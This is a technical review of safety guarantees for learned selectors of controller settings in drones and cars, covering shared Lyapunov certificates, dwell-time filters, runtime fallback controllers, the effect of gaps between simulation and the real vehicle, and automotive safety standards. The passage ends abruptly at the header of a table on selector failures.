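In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of 81 sets of feedback gains with a shared certificate. The gains determine how strongly a simulated four-rotor aircraft reacts to each kind of error. A network chooses one set every 0.1 seconds as the aircraft flies to a point just over a metre away and hovers there.

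The error state z has 14 components: the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk in three directions, plus the yaw angle and its rate. The controller uses a model of the aircraft to cancel its nonlinear behaviour, a technique called dynamic inversion. This leaves a linear equation for each gain set i:

z′ = A_i z − B d

where d is the fourth derivative of the reference path and acts on the error like a disturbance. The certificate consists of two positive definite matrices, P and Q, that satisfy

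A_iᵀP + P A_i ≼ −Q for i = 1, …, 81

The sign ≼ means that zᵀ(A_iᵀP + P A_i)z is at most −zᵀQz for every z. The left-hand side is the rate at which V(z) = zᵀPz changes when d is zero, so V is a common Lyapunov function for all 81 gain sets. If the size of d never exceeds d̄, then

V′ ≤ −α‖z‖² + β d̄²

where α and β are the same for every gain set.

The invariance argument looks at the surface where V equals some number ρ. On that surface, ‖z‖² is at least ρ/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. V therefore cannot rise there if

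ρ ≥ λβd̄²/α

The states with V ≤ ρ form an ellipsoid that the aircraft cannot leave once inside. If the ellipsoid fits within the permitted range of every error, an aircraft that starts in it always stays within those ranges. As with any common Lyapunov function, this holds however often the selector switches.

The disturbance sets a minimum for ρ, and the error limits set a maximum. A more abrupt reference path raises the minimum, and tighter error limits lower the maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, this argument gives no safe set, even though the controllers share a P.

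The theorem assumes that the model matches the aircraft exactly, that the inversion stays well behaved and that the motors never reach their limits. "Safe" here means that tracking errors stay within their permitted ranges. Tsai and colleagues state that the certificate doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays within other physical limits.

In the ordinary flying task, the aircraft starts with an error of at most five centimetres in each direction, so V starts at no more than 0.11 per cent of ρ. V grows with the square of the error, so an initial error about 30 times as large would still lie inside the ellipsoid. Tsai and colleagues therefore tested the certificate separately, from 100 starting states with V between 5 and 90 per cent of ρ. They made seven runs from each state, one with a fixed controller, one with each of five trained networks and one with a selector that chose at random.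 All 700 runs stayed inside the certified set, and the motors never reached their limits.

The 100 runs with random choices test arbitrary selection better than one lap with an untrained network would. The theorem already covers every sequence of choices in the ideal model, so the runs only need to test whether the inversion and the motors behave as assumed near the edge of the set. Tsai and colleagues note that their sampled checks don't prove this for the whole set. Their network first imitated a teacher, so they did not test an untrained one.

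The trained networks had an average hover error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 for a fixed controller from the middle of the list. Tsai and colleagues picked that controller beforehand, so one of the other 80 might have done better.

The shared certificate restricts how different the controllers can be. The gains depend on the roots of each controller's characteristic equation, which determine how quickly errors decay. Tsai and colleagues multiplied a standard set of roots by 0.8, 1 or 1.2 and combined the results with three settings for yaw. They also built a wider library with factors of 0.6, 1 and 1.6. Each of its 81 controllers was stable on its own, but the same calculation found no P that worked for all of them. A common function of another form could still exist for the wider library.

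### What the delay test compares

Tsai and colleagues also trained networks on the wider library. Under nominal conditions, all of these networks' runs were safe and on time, with a smaller hover error than the fixed controller's. Nothing in these flights showed that the certificate was missing.

The difference appeared when the sensor readings reached the controller 60 milliseconds late. "Safe" in this test had a looser meaning, requiring the aircraft to stay at least 15 centimetres above the ground, within six metres sideways and below a tilt of about 60 degrees. With the certified library, all 200 runs were safe. With the wider library, only 2 per cent were safe although 81.5 per cent met the arrival deadline, so most of the aircraft that arrived on time must have broken a safety limit during the run. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy kept the aircraft safe with either library.

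The wider library also contains more aggressive controllers, so this result may not show that the certificate protects against harmful switching. The gain on position error is proportional to the product of four roots, so multiplying every root by 1.2 roughly doubles the gain, and multiplying by 1.6 raises it to about 6.6 times its original value. A controller with high gains reacts strongly to old measurements, so it generally tolerates less delay. Some of the wider library's controllers might have failed with a 60-millisecond delay even without switching.

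Tsai and colleagues did not fly the wider library's 81 controllers individually with fixed settings. Flying them all through the same 40 scenarios would take nine hours of simulated time. If they all stayed safe, switching would be the likely cause of the failures. Without that test, the experiment cannot separate the effect of switching from that of the individual controllers, and the theorem does not cover delay.

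Tsai and colleagues leave driving to future work. A car would be harder to certify this way because its response to steering changes with speed, so one P would have to work for every configuration at every speed. Dynamic inversion also cannot produce forces beyond the tyres' grip. The Munich MPC is not a fixed linear feedback, so its configurations have no matrices A_i to put into the condition.

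### A filter that makes the selector wait

Controllers without a common function can still be safe if each one stays active for long enough. Nakamura and colleagues enforce this with a filter between the selector and the controllers. The selector requests a controller at every step, and the filter allows a switch only if the current controller has been active for at least τ steps. If this minimum dwell time is long enough, the state stays bounded for any sequence of requests.

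Nakamura and colleagues give a numerical example with four linear controllers. Each is stable on its own, but alternating between two of them at every step multiplies the error by about 1.18 every two steps, or more than sixtyfold in 50 steps. The four share an overshoot factor of 5.2 and a decay factor of 0.78 per step, so the dwell time must exceed 6.6 steps. They set it to 7.

In the first tests, costs changed at random, and the learner did about as well without the filter as with it. Those tests had not exposed the danger of switching rapidly between the two incompatible controllers. A later test used a sequence of costs designed to encourage such switching, and the state became much larger without the filter but stayed small with it.

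The guaranteed bound is very loose in this example, where the system starts at zero and faces disturbances of size at most 0.2. For any single controller, the formula gives a bound of 4.7 on the size of the state. With switching, the bound is 289 for a dwell time of 7 and 34 for a dwell time of 14. A designer can therefore tighten the guarantee by making the selector wait longer between switches.

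The theorem assumes bounded disturbances and controllers that recover exponentially from any starting state, with known constants. With real tyres, a controller cannot guarantee recovery from every state, because a car already sliding may not recover under any configuration. A version for cars would have to limit the starting states and prove that the overshoot after each switch stays inside the region where the constants apply.

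The enforced wait worsens long-run performance only slightly, according to Nakamura and colleagues' analysis. They measure performance by regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best single controller in hindsight. With N controllers and T steps, the expected regret grows in proportion to √(T log N), the best possible rate for the simpler problem of learning which of several experts to follow. Holding each choice for longer increases the regret bound but does not change this rate.

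The Munich selector already waits 1.6 seconds between choices, so knowing the controllers' overshoot and decay constants would help more than adding the filter. The filter would matter if the timing changed. Zarrouki and colleagues mention that events, rather than a fixed schedule, could trigger the weight updates, and several events in quick succession could then cause rapid switching.

### A fallback for controllers that lack a certificate

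All these proofs require a known model. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues consider a system with several modes, each with its own linear equations. The algorithm has to learn these equations while it controls the system. After each switch, an outside agent announces the next mode, and the algorithm decides when to switch to it and which feedback gain to use until then.

The designer supplies an approximate model of each mode and a fallback gain known to stabilise it. On entering a mode, the algorithm checks whether it has enough data to trust a learned gain:

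(n + c)^(1/2 − ζ) ≥ log(2dt/δ)

Here n is the number of steps the system has spent in this mode so far, t is the total number of steps, d is the number of state variables, and δ sets the accepted probability of failure. c and ζ are design constants. If the condition holds, the algorithm uses the learned gain, and otherwise it uses the fallback. Because the right-hand side grows only logarithmically with time, the algorithm uses the fallback less and less often in modes that keep recurring.

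The algorithm then calculates how long to stay in the mode:

τ = ln(ρχ/ᾱ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

Each mode has its own quadratic Lyapunov function. ρ and χ describe how unevenly the current and next modes' functions, respectively, weight different kinds of error. Apart from the effect of noise, the current function falls by at least a fraction η per step. ᾱ is the factor by which the designer wants the squared error to shrink before the next switch. With ρ = χ = 5, η = 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.5, the system must stay in the current mode for 38 steps.

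With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the expected squared size of the state at the next switch is then at most ᾱ times its present value, plus a term for noise. This guarantee is weaker than one that keeps the state within a limit at all times. If a car's expected squared distance from its line is 0.04 square metres (a typical error of 20 centimetres), that alone implies only that the car has at most a 4 per cent chance of being more than a metre away at any given switch. Over the 68 switching times of a Monteblanco run, a 4 per cent bound at each switch guarantees very little about the run as a whole, although the true chance may be much smaller.

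The outside agent may announce the modes in any order, so an untrained selector could take its place. The selector would have to announce each mode one switch ahead, because the holding time depends on both the current and the next mode. The Munich selector could probably do this, as its 3.04-second preview covers the current 1.6-second interval and most of the next. But it could no longer choose when to switch.

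The learning has its own drawbacks. The algorithm adds random variation to the input to gather informative data, whether it is using learned or fallback gains. In a car, this would mean small, unplanned steering or pedal movements. The algorithm may also stay in a mode longer than necessary while its estimates are uncertain. The proof applies only to linear modes without hard limits, so it does not cover a car near the limit of its grip.

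A driving catalogue could use the same certify-or-fall-back rule without the online learning. If a selector picked an unverified entry, such as a cluster centre that was never simulated itself, the software could load a verified configuration instead. This would protect against bad entries, but ruling out harmful sequences of good ones would still require a separate proof.

### Checking each choice as the car drives

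A runtime check uses the car's current state, which an offline list can't do. The Simplex architecture has two controllers, a capable one that normally drives and a simple one with a safety proof. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. A safety filter can intervene more gently by replacing an unsafe command with the closest safe one.

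The double-integrator car with the gains k = 1 and k = 100 shows how such a check would work. Suppose the lane edges are 1.5 metres either side of the line and k = 100 is the reserve controller. All states with V₁₀₀ ≤ 1,591 lie inside the lane, and the reserve controller keeps the car in this set once it is there. When the selector requests a configuration for 1.6 seconds, the software predicts the path and accepts the request only if the car would stay in the lane throughout and end inside the set. Otherwise, the reserve controller drives. If the car starts inside the set, it is back there after every accepted request and stays there during every intervention, so it never leaves the lane.

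If the car is at rest one metre from its line, the check accepts k = 1, because after 1.6 seconds V₁₀₀ would be only about 228. If k = 100 has been active for 0.11 seconds when the request for k = 1 arrives, the software rejects the request because it predicts that the car would stop 1.68 metres past the line. Whether a configuration is safe therefore depends on the car's state when it is selected, which no test from a single starting state can reveal.

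With such a check, the selector can request any configuration, even an unstable or untested one. The designer needs only one proven controller, but must also have a set of states from which that controller can recover and a prediction accurate enough to rely on. For a car among other road users, that set is hard to compute. If the designer makes it too small, the reserve controller will do much of the driving and the learned selector will add little. Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña's MPC has a similar rule for rejecting a change of weights, but it checks stability instead of lane limits.

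*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) describes a highway planner with a similar division of labour but no proof of safety. A learned policy proposes a trajectory, and an MPC uses it as the starting point for its own optimisation, which includes collision constraints. The MPC does not have to follow the proposal, which is mainly meant to help it find better plans. A fast MPC that simplifies its problem around an existing trajectory finds only the best plan nearby, so it might stay behind a slow lorry when overtaking would be better. Fischer and colleagues report that, in highway simulations, the combined planner was safer and performed better than either the MPC or the learned policy alone.

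Their MPC is not a safety filter in the strict sense because its collision constraints are soft. The constraints are also linear approximations around the proposed trajectory, so a poor proposal could make them inaccurate. The policy is trained to avoid danger using a safety index based on the distance to other vehicles and how that distance is changing, but Fischer and colleagues do not formally prove that this index keeps the car within the safe states.

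A designer could turn this planner into a real filter by making the collision constraints hard and requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, such as a standstill out of the way of traffic. Whenever the software found no new plan, it would keep following the last accepted one. The learned policy could then propose anything, but the safety proof would still depend on assumptions about how other drivers may behave.

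### The designs compared with the 2024 catalogue

Enforcing a dwell time would require the smallest change to the Munich controller, while a runtime filter would depend least on the quality of the catalogue. A designer could also combine them, for example by using a dwell time in normal driving and a filter for the lane edges. Each guarantee below applies only to a system that meets the assumptions of its theorem.

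| Design | What the designer must establish | What the selector may do | What the proof guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 catalogue | Each configuration works alone in simulation | Choose any entry every 1.6 seconds | Nothing about switching | Offline search |
| Shared certificate | One function that every controller lowers | Choose any entry at any time | Errors stay within a fixed set | Controllers must be fairly similar |
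| Enforced dwell time | Overshoot and decay constants for every controller | Request any entry at any time | Errors stay below a bound, which may be wide | Some changes come late |
| Certification with fallback | A stabilising gain and an approximate model for each mode | Name modes in any order, one switch ahead | With high probability, the expected squared error shrinks between switches, apart from noise | Longer holds and deliberate input noise |
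| Runtime filter | A reserve controller and the states from which it can recover | Request anything, even untested entries | The chosen limits always hold | A recoverable set that is hard to compute, and possibly frequent interventions |

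## From the simulated vehicle to the real one

The proofs so far apply to a car that moves as its model predicts, or deviates from it by no more than a known amount. The catalogue also depends on a model, because Zarrouki and colleagues checked their configurations only in simulation. If the real van behaves differently from the simulated one, a configuration can fail on the road even if the policy never switches to another set of weights.

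The 2024 paper takes its vehicle models from the group's 2023 paper on stochastic MPC. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) lists that 2023 paper among those that evaluate controllers on a single-track vehicle model. The catalogue's checks therefore probably used a simulated van with one wheel per axle.

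### What a simulated car can leave out

Suppose rain limits the tyres to a sideways acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. The Munich controller's own limit is 5.866, so the optimiser will still plan to take a 60-metre bend at 18.8 metres per second, which is too fast for the tyres to hold the van on that path. If the van doesn't slow down, it will be about 1.2 metres outside its planned path after 1.6 seconds, but braking would use grip that it needs for cornering. The van's sideways acceleration stays below the controller's limit because the tyres can't produce more than 4.9. The offline search's condition on the controller's constraints therefore still holds, but its condition on lateral deviation may not.

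Load transfer changes the grip of each tyre even on a dry road. For a hypothetical van with a centre of gravity 0.7 metres high and a wheelbase of 3.1 metres, braking at 3.5 metres per second squared moves about 8 per cent of the weight from the rear axle to the front. If the axles carried equal loads before, the rear tyres lose about a sixth of their load and a similar share of their grip. A configuration that tracks the reference speed strictly may brake hard entering a bend. The rear may then slide on a real road, though the same braking looks harmless in a simulator with fixed axle loads. Cornering also shifts weight to the outer wheels, which a single-track model can't represent because it has no separate left and right wheels.

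Real cars also respond late. Gadgil and Tomar put typical sensor delays at tens to hundreds of milliseconds and note that simplified control models often neglect actuator delays. If every response arrives late by a fixed time, controller k from the double-integrator switching example stays stable only while the delay is below about 0.74/√k seconds, which is 0.74 seconds for k = 1 and 74 milliseconds for k = 100. An actuator that responds at once but builds up gradually also makes k = 100 unstable if the time constant of the build-up exceeds 0.14 seconds.

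A search that rewards small errors in a delay-free simulator will tend to favour fast controllers, such as the one with k = 100, which tolerate delay least well. The 2024 paper mentions no delay in its simulations.

Finally, the car's exact position is available in a simulator, but on the road the software has to estimate it. If the estimate is 30 centimetres to the left of the true position, the van will drive 30 centimetres too far to the right even when the estimated position is exactly on the controller's line. Errors in other quantities affect the constraints directly. The controller calculates sideways acceleration as speed times yaw rate, so at 37.5 metres per second an error of 0.05 radians per second in the yaw rate changes the result by 1.9 metres per second squared, about a third of the limit.

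### Simulation against one real lap

Sagmeister and colleagues measured how much such omissions matter. They used data from the Munich racing team's fastest autonomous lap at Monza in June 2023, in which a Dallara AV-21 race car reached 267 kilometres per hour and sideways accelerations of 15 metres per second squared. They fed the lap's recorded target trajectories to the same control software that had driven the car, but this time the software controlled a simulated car with 35 state variables. Then they simplified or altered one aspect of the simulated car at a time and repeated the lap 30 times with each version.

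Their main measure was the largest lateral error during the lap.

| Simulated car | Average gap to the real car's largest lateral error |
|---|---|
| Full model | about 0.1 m |
| 10 per cent less downforce | about 0.1 m |
| Actuators that respond instantly | about 0.1 m |
| No load transfer | about 0.2 m |
| Single-track car, or simplified or altered tyres | 0.3 to 0.4 m |

A gap of 0.3 to 0.4 metres was more than 40 per cent of the real value. Except for the version with 10 per cent less grip, all the simulated cars tended to stay closer to the line than the real one. They therefore tended to understate the deviation, which is the worse kind of error for a safety check. The catalogue's designers apparently wanted maximum deviations below about half a metre, and an error of this size would use up most of that.

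Sagmeister and colleagues also simulated the lap at higher and lower speeds. They had no real laps at those speeds, so they compared each simplified model with their full one. The effect of most simplifications grew steeply as the car approached the limit of grip. Close to that limit, reducing grip by 10 per cent changed the car's behaviour over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications did. They conclude that correct tyre parameters matter more than modelling every effect in detail. But the errors from single-track models and instant actuators didn't shrink when the car drove more gently, and the team advises against using single-track models to evaluate controllers at all.

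The Munich van drives more gently than a race car. Ordinary tyres can usually sustain accelerations of 8 or 9 m/s² on dry asphalt, well above the controller's limit of 5.866 m/s², so a small error in the assumed grip may do little harm there, but on a wet road that margin can disappear. The delay and the wheels that the simulation leaves out could matter on both dry and wet roads.

These figures come from a single real lap in a very stiff car. Sagmeister and colleagues had also fitted the full model to recorded data, so its gap of 0.1 metres is closer to a best case than to a prediction for an unfamiliar road. On the other hand, their controller, unlike the 2024 Munich one, was designed to withstand disturbances and model errors, and they expect that a simpler controller could show larger differences between the models.

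### When the model changes

The catalogue is tied to one set of model parameters because a changed prediction model needs new cost weights. Changing the parameters means repeating the offline search and then retraining the selector. Both steps are automatic, which is an advantage over tuning by hand.

It is harder to tell when a rebuild is due. A van handles differently when it carries six passengers and their luggage, or when it has winter tyres. The software may keep its old prediction model in each case, but the catalogue's evidence is then about a different vehicle. The selector's listed inputs include neither load nor grip, so it could detect such a change only through larger tracking errors. In 2024, the group planned to study how to choose weights automatically for various model parameters.

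In their September 2026 paper, Zarrouki and colleagues trained policies for two simulated race cars, and the results give an idea of how specific weights are to a vehicle. The cars differ in mass by only about 2 per cent, but they also have different tyres, aerodynamics and actuators. Each car needed its own limits on the weights and its own policy.

### Leaving room for error

Robust MPC can work with an imperfect model. It assumes a limit on the model's error and plans far enough inside the constraints to allow for it.

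Suppose that in every step, the car ends up at most a distance w from where the model predicted. A second controller steers it back towards the plan and reduces any existing deviation to a fraction ρ of its size per step. The deviation can then never exceed

w + ρw + ρ²w + … = w / (1 − ρ)

With w at 2 centimetres and ρ at 0.9, this is 20 centimetres. If the lane edges are 1.5 metres either side of the line, the planner has to stay within 1.3 metres to keep the real car within 1.5. Engineers call the band around the plan a tube. The actuator limits need a similar margin so that the second controller always has some steering left to use.

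The tightened limits don't depend on the cost weights, so with a suitable terminal set, the earlier argument about weights and constraints still works on an imperfectly modelled car, and any selector may choose any weights. But the designer has to know w. If rain doubles it to 4 centimetres, the tube extends 40 centimetres on each side, and a planner that allows for only 20 no longer guarantees safety.

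Zarrouki, Nunes and Betz (2023), in *R²NMPC*, applied a related method to the simulated Volkswagen. They describe the possible error in the predicted state by an ellipsoid with matrix Σ, which changes along the plan:

Σ_next = A Σ Aᵀ + B W Bᵀ

Here A describes how an existing error grows or shrinks over one step, B how disturbances enter, and W how large they can be. A constraint h ≤ h_max then becomes

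h + √( ∇hᵀ Σ ∇h ) ≤ h_max

where ∇h describes how strongly h reacts to each part of the state. The square root is the back-off, the margin that the plan has to leave. It is large when the state is very uncertain or when the constraint is sensitive to that uncertainty.

Suppose that only the yaw rate of the van in the 60-metre bend is uncertain, by up to 0.05 radians per second. At 18.8 metres per second, the back-off lowers the sideways acceleration that the van may plan from 5.87 to 5.00 metres per second squared. If the yaw rate is then 0.05 higher than planned, the acceleration is 5.94, slightly over the limit. The margin is a little too small because the formula treats the constraint as a straight line near the planned state, when it is curved.

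Zarrouki and colleagues tested the method on Monteblanco with severe errors in the measured state. In 6,000 control steps, the ordinary MPC broke its acceleration constraint 96 times and the new controller 17 times. The largest lateral deviation fell from 1.61 to 1.34 metres, although the ordinary controller tracked the line slightly better on average. The new controller computed about 144 solutions per second, more than the 50 the van needs.

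This is a large improvement but not a guarantee, since there were still 17 violations. The controller allowed for disturbances only in the speeds and yaw rate, while the simulation also disturbed the position, heading and steering angle. Adding a margin doesn't always help. A more complete version, which calculated the uncertainty inside the optimisation, broke the constraint in 6.2 per cent of the steps, about four times as often as the ordinary MPC.

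A selector could weaken this method. To save time, the controller calculates the back-off from its previous solution, assuming that consecutive solutions are similar. When a selector changes the weights, the new plan may differ sharply from the old one, so the back-off is briefly based on a plan that the van is no longer following. Zarrouki and colleagues tested fixed weights and recommend further study of sudden changes in the reference, which would cause the same problem.

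Stochastic MPC replaces the worst case with a probability, for example by requiring the plan to satisfy each constraint with at least 95 per cent probability at each step. If the errors follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the designer multiplies the square root above by 1.64. This usually restricts the car less than a worst-case margin, but it accepts some violations, and the probability is only as accurate as the assumed distribution. In the group's other 2023 design, the learned selector chooses how much margin to leave, so it can reduce the protection that would make an arbitrary choice of weights acceptable.

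### Two race cars and a deliberately wrong model

In the September 2026 paper, Zarrouki and colleagues deliberately made the simulated cars differ from the controller's prediction model. They simulated a Dallara AV-24 and a Super Formula EAV-24, both of which exceed 80 metres per second. The simulation calculates tyre forces wheel by wheel, varies downforce with speed and limits how fast the actuators move. The controller's model merges the wheels of each axle, simplifies downforce and ignores that braking and cornering share a tyre's limited grip.

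This mismatch affects the learning as well as the driving. The solver's sensitivities, which give a direction for adjusting the weights, come from the prediction model, so that direction may be wrong for the car. The 2026 method therefore trains by reinforcement learning on the simulated car's measured results and uses the solver's direction only as a hint. One of its four variants multiplies each learning step by

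α = clip( 1 + λρ, 0, α_max )

where ρ is now a measure of how well the solver's direction agrees with the one from reinforcement learning, and λ sets how much this matters. The "clip" keeps α between zero and α_max, so disagreement can stop a learning step but never reverse it.

On Monza, a policy trained only on the solver's directions scored −81.9, where zero is perfect. Plain reinforcement learning scored −38.3 and the best combination of the two scored −33.2. On Laguna Seca, a track none of the policies had trained on, the solver-only policy scored −120.6, plain reinforcement learning −43.7 and the best combination there −37.9. The combined methods also needed up to 70.6 per cent fewer samples than plain reinforcement learning to match its best average score. Learning from the model alone did much worse, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to the wrong model, because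 that method also explores less. Zarrouki and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically vary the type or size of the mismatch. They also chose this mismatch themselves, whereas a real car's may include effects that nobody thought of.

This design has fixed limits on its seven weights instead of a catalogue. The group derived those limits from tuning fixed-weight controllers on each car. If each limit comes from a different controller that worked, the 128 corners of the permitted range combine extremes that nobody has tried together. The policy also outputs new weights every 0.02 seconds, 80 times as often as the 2024 selector chose, so the dwell-time argument no longer applies, although the weights may often change only gradually.

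An untrained network starts near the middle of the permitted range because the group sets its output offset to zero. Its average choice should therefore resemble a fixed compromise, but training adds random variation. An episode ends early, with a penalty, if the solver fails repeatedly or the car leaves the track. Zarrouki and colleagues keep all learning in simulation because exploring near the limit in a full-scale race car would be "unsafe and costly". The 2024 claim concerned a checked catalogue, so this doesn't contradict it, but the newer design comes with no similar promise for untrained policies.

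### What "directly transferable" assumes

The September 2026 paper also refers to tests in which the group ran the same MPC implementations on real cars at Yas Marina and Modena in April and June 2025. The weights varied during the drive, but a rule-based policy chose them, not a learned one. Zarrouki and colleagues argue that learned policies are "directly transferable to the validated controller stack" because only the policy changes.

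This is convincing as a statement about software. Both kinds of policy send seven numbers to the same controller, so replacing one with the other should need little engineering. The real runs also showed, as a simulation can't, that the solver was fast enough on the car's computer, that the actuators accepted its commands, and that the prediction model was good enough for racing.

The 2025 runs tested the weights that one set of rules chose, in the order it chose them. A learned policy may use other weights, change them faster or combine them differently. Treating the runs as evidence that the learned policy is safe therefore assumes that switching is harmless and that the controller is safe with every policy, which is the inheritance claim itself.

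There is also reason to expect the learned policies to behave differently on a real car, because they depend heavily on the car's recent tracking errors, which they receive as inputs. Without these inputs, the best score of a policy trained by plain reinforcement learning fell from −38.3 to −81.6. Tracking errors change when the car doesn't match the simulator. Larger errors lead the policy to choose different weights, which affect the next errors, and this loop may lead to situations that never occurred in training.

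One easy precaution would be to replay the 2025 recordings to a learned policy and log the weights it would have chosen. If many of them fell outside the range the rules used, the earlier runs would provide little evidence about the policy. Weights inside that range would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the recorded car doesn't respond to the policy's choices. The group lists validating the learned policies on a physical vehicle as future work.

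### Learned policies on physical vehicles

An earlier project, *RL-MPC* (2023), did test learned weights on a full-size car. Its network sets the cost weights of a steering controller. The network trained in a simulator on a single path, with the car at constant speed on each lap. The team then tested it on a Lincoln MKZ sedan at the Isuzu Technical Center of America's closed test track.

In simulation on the same track, the average lateral error was 0.40 metres with hand-tuned fixed weights and 0.30 metres with the version of the policy that the team later put on the car. On the real car, the average error was larger than in simulation and the steering was more aggressive. The team suspects the prediction model, a simple bicycle model without tyre forces. If the car's heading drifts further than the controller predicted, the controller has to steer more to correct it. They also blame delays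 in the communication software and the solver.

According to the abstract, the learned weights also gave considerably better tracking in the on-board tests. But the results include no on-board figures for fixed weights, so readers can't tell whether learning helped or whether any controller would have done worse on the real car. The network was already trained before these tests, so they provide no evidence about untrained policies.

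Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, did start with an untrained policy on a physical car, a one-tenth-scale racer. After about 20 minutes of learning on the track, its lap times were up to 11.5 per cent shorter than those of the best conventional controller. The policy adds a correction to a conventional controller's commands rather than choosing weights. The correction can change steering by at most 0.15 radians and speed by between −0.5 and +2 metres per second.

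Hildisch and colleagues used a software check for safety instead of relying on these limits. If the car crosses the track boundary or points too far from its reference direction, the software switches the policy off and the conventional controller drives alone. In most of their set-ups, the policy may resume one second after the car is back within 10 centimetres of its line. The permitted angle grows after each completed lap and shrinks after each boundary violation.

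This is not direct evidence against the catalogue, because a correction added after the conventional controller has run can cause problems that a change of weights can't. But it does show that a team limited an untrained policy's choices and still added a fallback, even on a car that could do little damage in a crash.

### Counting failure-free runs

Physical tests can put a number on the remaining risk, but they need many runs. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

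(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 failure-free runs, the failure probability could still be about 3 per cent. The same reasoning applies to driving time, so showing that a car fails less than once per million hours takes about three million hours of driving without a failure.

The runs have to resemble the intended use. A hundred laps of one dry track in one afternoon share their weather, tyres and road surface, so they are closer to one test of those conditions than to a hundred. The software must also stay the same. If the group retrains the selector after 300 clean runs, it has to restart the count, unless a proof covers every selector. A valid inheritance argument would provide that proof, so it would be very useful in practice.

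Simulated runs can't simply be added to n, because they only bound how often the simulated car fails. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of cases that pass in simulation but fail on the road. A million clean simulated runs would show that the first rate is negligible. To bound the second without further assumptions, engineers would have to repeat some randomly chosen cases on the real car. If they repeated 20 and all went well, the second rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The 20 real runs alone would have given the same bound on the real failure rate.

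Simulation can contribute more if engineers know how far it can be wrong. If they had good evidence that the real van never strays more than 0.4 metres further from its line than the simulated one, they could require simulated runs to stay 0.4 metres inside the permitted deviation. Any run that did so would then be evidence that the real van would stay within the permitted deviation too. Sagmeister and colleagues' largest average gap was about that size, but it was an average, not an upper limit, and it came from one lap of a race car. Engineers would have to set the van's margin from measurements of the van itself, loaded and empty, on wet and dry roads.

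## How functional-safety standards would treat the selector

A manufacturer that wanted to use the Munich controller in a production van would have to turn its test results and proofs into an argument that other engineers can check. Three ISO documents and one standard from UL, an American safety organisation, describe what this argument should cover.

### Faults, insufficiencies and AI

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. It excludes the nominal performance of these systems (ISO, 2018), so it does not cover a controller that works as designed but steers badly.

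Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the harm (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to avert the harm (C1 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which the result depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower gives QM (quality management), for which the standard requires no safety measures. If a van leaves its lane at 130 kilometres per hour with nobody watching the road, the rating is S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. With an attentive driver who can normally correct the error, C3 becomes C2 and the result is ASIL C.

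ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from gaps in a function's specification or performance (ISO, 2022). The standard is meant for functions that rely on complex sensors to understand the car's situation, and it excludes existing systems with well-established tests, such as stability control. A conventional path-tracking controller might fall under that exception, but a neural network that changes the controller's weights would be unlikely to. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) argue in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* that the standard suits learned vehicle controllers, because a policy that fails on an unfamiliar road surface hasn't malfunctioned. A harmful sequence of sound configurations is also this kind of hazard, because the car leaves its lane even though the network computes its outputs correctly and each configuration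 behaves as it did in its test.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification that ranks below a full international standard, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It covers insufficient outputs as well as software and hardware errors, and focuses on machine learning without detailing particular methods (ISO, 2024). According to Abbaspour and colleagues, its data documentation requirements apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, a list that omits reinforcement learning. They also report that a modified AI system needs a new approval before it returns to operation, so a selector that kept learning on the road would need one after every update.

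*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient for a component that estimates battery charge, because the component uses no complex sensors. That reasoning doesn't apply to the selector, because its inputs include tracking errors, which the software calculates using an estimate of the car's position.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for vehicles at automation Levels 3 to 5, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road constantly, and recommends complementing them with UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

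| Standard | Current edition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 on 14 October |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | ISO has had a revision at the working-draft stage since July |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | ISO registered the general requirements of a full standard on 7 October |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Still the most recent edition |

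The new ISO 8800 series will start with requirements that apply to any AI technology and cover particular methods in later parts. A separate technical report is meant to apply the current document, ISO PAS 8800, to examples. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists that work as begun in June 2026. For now, a manufacturer would have to work out for itself what these documents mean for a policy that selects controller settings.

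### Five ways the selector can fail

To derive their tests, Chandra Shekar and colleagues start from a physical danger, find the control decision that would cause it, and then find the conditions that make that decision more likely. For the selector, the danger is that the van leaves its lane. The selector decides only which index to send and when.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect on the car | Protection outside the network |
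|---|---|---|---|
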